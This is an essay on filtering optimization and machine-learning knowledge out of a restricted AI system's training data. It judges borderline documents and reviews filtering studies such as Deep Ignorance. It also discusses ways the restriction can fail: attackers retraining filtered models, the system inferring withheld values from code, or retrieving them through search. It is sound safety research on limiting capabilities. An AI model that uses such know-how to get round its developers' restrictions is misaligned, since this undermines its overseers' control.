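|---|---|---|---|
| Convex optimization textbook | keeps it | keeps it, unless keywords mislead the filter | removes any examples with networks |
| Numerical analysis paper on the polar decomposition | keeps it | keeps it | removes any mention of training networks |
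| Paper that proves a convex bound and fits it to language-model runs | removes it | removes it | keeps the theorem |
| Post introducing an optimizer with tuned coefficients | misses it | removes it | may keep some linear algebra |
| Technical report with training settings | misses it if it appeared only on a company's website | removes it | removes the settings it finds |

The textbook should stay because it teaches general material: gradient descent, momentum and the inequalities behind the bounds on decay schedules. Its examples may include logistic regression, which some people count as machine learning and others as statistics. Under the rule above, these examples stay because they contain no information about networks. A stricter judge might cut a chapter on stochastic gradients, since training networks is now their best-known use, but Robbins and Monro published the basic theory in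 1951, and a system that knew calculus and probability could probably reinvent it.

The polar decomposition paper should also stay, because nobody was using the iteration to train networks when Björck and Bowie published it in 1971. A newer paper is harder to judge. Suppose it presents a polynomial designed for five steps of low-precision arithmetic and accepts singular values anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3. Numerical analysts usually want many correct digits, so a reader could suspect from this tolerance that the intended application doesn't need them. The developers should delete any mention of Muon and any tests on networks, but they could keep the rest. A cautious judge would remove the entire paper, which would lose little because older papers cover most of the same mathematics.

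The developers should keep only part of the paper by Schaipp and colleagues, which compares a convex bound with the loss curves of language models. The theorem and its proof can stay because they use no facts about networks. The loss curves and tuned learning rates should go, along with every statement that the bound and the curves agree, including the paper's title. Judges could differ over the worked examples, in which Schaipp and colleagues evaluate the bound for a constant learning rate with a cooldown over the last fifth of the run. The calculation is general, but they chose that schedule because practitioners use it. A reader could learn from the example which schedule deserves attention, so it should probably go too. If the developers can only keep or remove whole documents, they should remove this one, since papers on pure optimization contain similar bounds.

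The post that introduced Muon should be removed entirely, because textbooks already cover its linear algebra and most of the rest came from training runs. A lenient judge might keep the search for a polynomial with the steepest slope at zero as an exercise in approximation. That would be safe only after removing the remark that the result is useful for gradients and the permitted range of final values, which also came from training runs.

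A technical report such as *K2-Horizon* should also be removed in full. Reports give settings in tables, captions, footnotes and appendices. A judge who wanted to preserve the system's programming skills might try to keep the ordinary engineering, such as saving checkpoints and restarting failed jobs, and miss a line that reveals much of the training recipe. Developers who want the system to know what current AI can do could write a short summary of the test results for it.

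### What filtering has achieved in other fields

Experiments on biology and medicine show that filtering can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. One version removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main corpus. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

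The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model. The best methods for suppressing knowledge after training failed much sooner, even when the retraining used only ordinary Wikipedia text.

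The filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient for medicine, and removing individual tokens made it 7,000 times less efficient. The effect grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in subjects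 further from medicine.

Rathi and Radford's results depend on accurate labels. When they flipped some labels at random, even small error rates made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. A large language model following written instructions was the best at classifying artificial test documents, but adding it as a second check on real training data made the filter worse than a small classifier trained on labeled examples. Developers of a restricted system would therefore do well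 to label many borderline documents like the five above, and to judge the filter by the models trained on the text it keeps.

### Why optimization may be harder to separate

Optimization shares much of its vocabulary with other fields, unlike biological threats, which have distinctive terms. "Gradient", "momentum" and "step size" appear throughout physics and engineering, and a "transformer" is also an electrical device. A filter that removed every document with two such words would remove much of what the system needs. Filtering was imprecise even in biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of those it flagged were hazardous.

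Mistakes of this kind mostly harm neighboring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly reduced knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model, and likewise found that deleting those parts mainly affected neighboring subjects. For machine learning, these subjects are optimization, statistics and numerical analysis, which a restricted system is meant to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) suggests that removing the knowledge after training would also harm neighboring subjects.

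Removing texts from neighboring fields as well may not help much. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and compared a filter that removed only biology articles with one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Restoring normal performance on biology took 85 million tokens of retraining after the first filter and 92 million after the second, an increase of only 8 percent. If machine learning behaves similarly, the developers gain little by also removing the optimization textbook.

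The Marin recipe also fits in eight lines, whereas dangerous biology involves many separate facts. A user could paste the recipe into a prompt, or the system could find it with a search tool, and the open-book experiment suggests that the system could then use it. The developers would therefore have to filter the system's search results as well as its training text.

Retraining is also easier for machine learning than for biology, because anyone can download machine-learning papers for free. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining on biology took about 17 hours on two processors, so they expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The collection of biology papers and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to build. *DETER* (2026) tests a possible remedy, occasional training updates that use the withheld text to make the subject harder to learn later.

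In the closest experiment to date, described in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used keywords to remove discussion of AI systems. The keywords flagged 9.3 percent of the main corpus. The researchers wanted to change how models behave, and they deliberately preserved basic knowledge of AI. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with text on optimizers.

### Objections to withholding

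One objection is that the system would lose general ability. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* discusses whether machine-learning papers improve reasoning, as computer code seems to, but its author expects the loss to be small and would accept it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides some evidence against that expectation. It compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million weights did better when trained on the raw text. Even adding documents whose words were in random order helped.

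Those filters, however, removed between half and 98 percent of the text and selected for quality rather than subject, so a narrow filter should have a smaller effect. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the 2025 experiments, reports only a slight drop in general knowledge from the stronger of the two filters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, filtering had a larger effect on the removed skills, while its effect on other skills stayed small. These averages could still hide a loss in mathematics. Chen and colleagues saw no clear harm to general knowledge, prose or code, but their results for mathematics were too noisy to show whether it suffered. A restricted system therefore needs its own tests in optimization and statistics.

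The system would also be less useful for research on AI safety, which often involves training networks and studying how they learn. The forum post's author replies that developers could first check a filtered model for safety and then retrain it on the missing research. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that restoring the missing knowledge would be fairly cheap for a developer but expensive for an outsider. Roland and colleagues put the sensitive knowledge into separate modules, which a developer could enable only for trusted users. All these proposals lift the restriction for some users, so they help only if developers can control who gets access. A system intended mainly for safety research probably shouldn't have this restriction.

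A third objection is that a capable system could work out what the developers removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can combine hints from many training documents. Models trained only on separate input-output pairs from an unknown function could state its definition, but unreliably, especially when the models were small and the structure was complex. Larger models may do better, and Rathi and Radford warn that they might also learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

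A restricted system could infer that β₂ should be 0.95 from a thousand program files that set it to 0.95, but not from convex analysis. The developers should therefore filter code, including configuration files and the default values in software libraries, as carefully as papers. However, no text filter can prevent the system from recovering such values by experiment.
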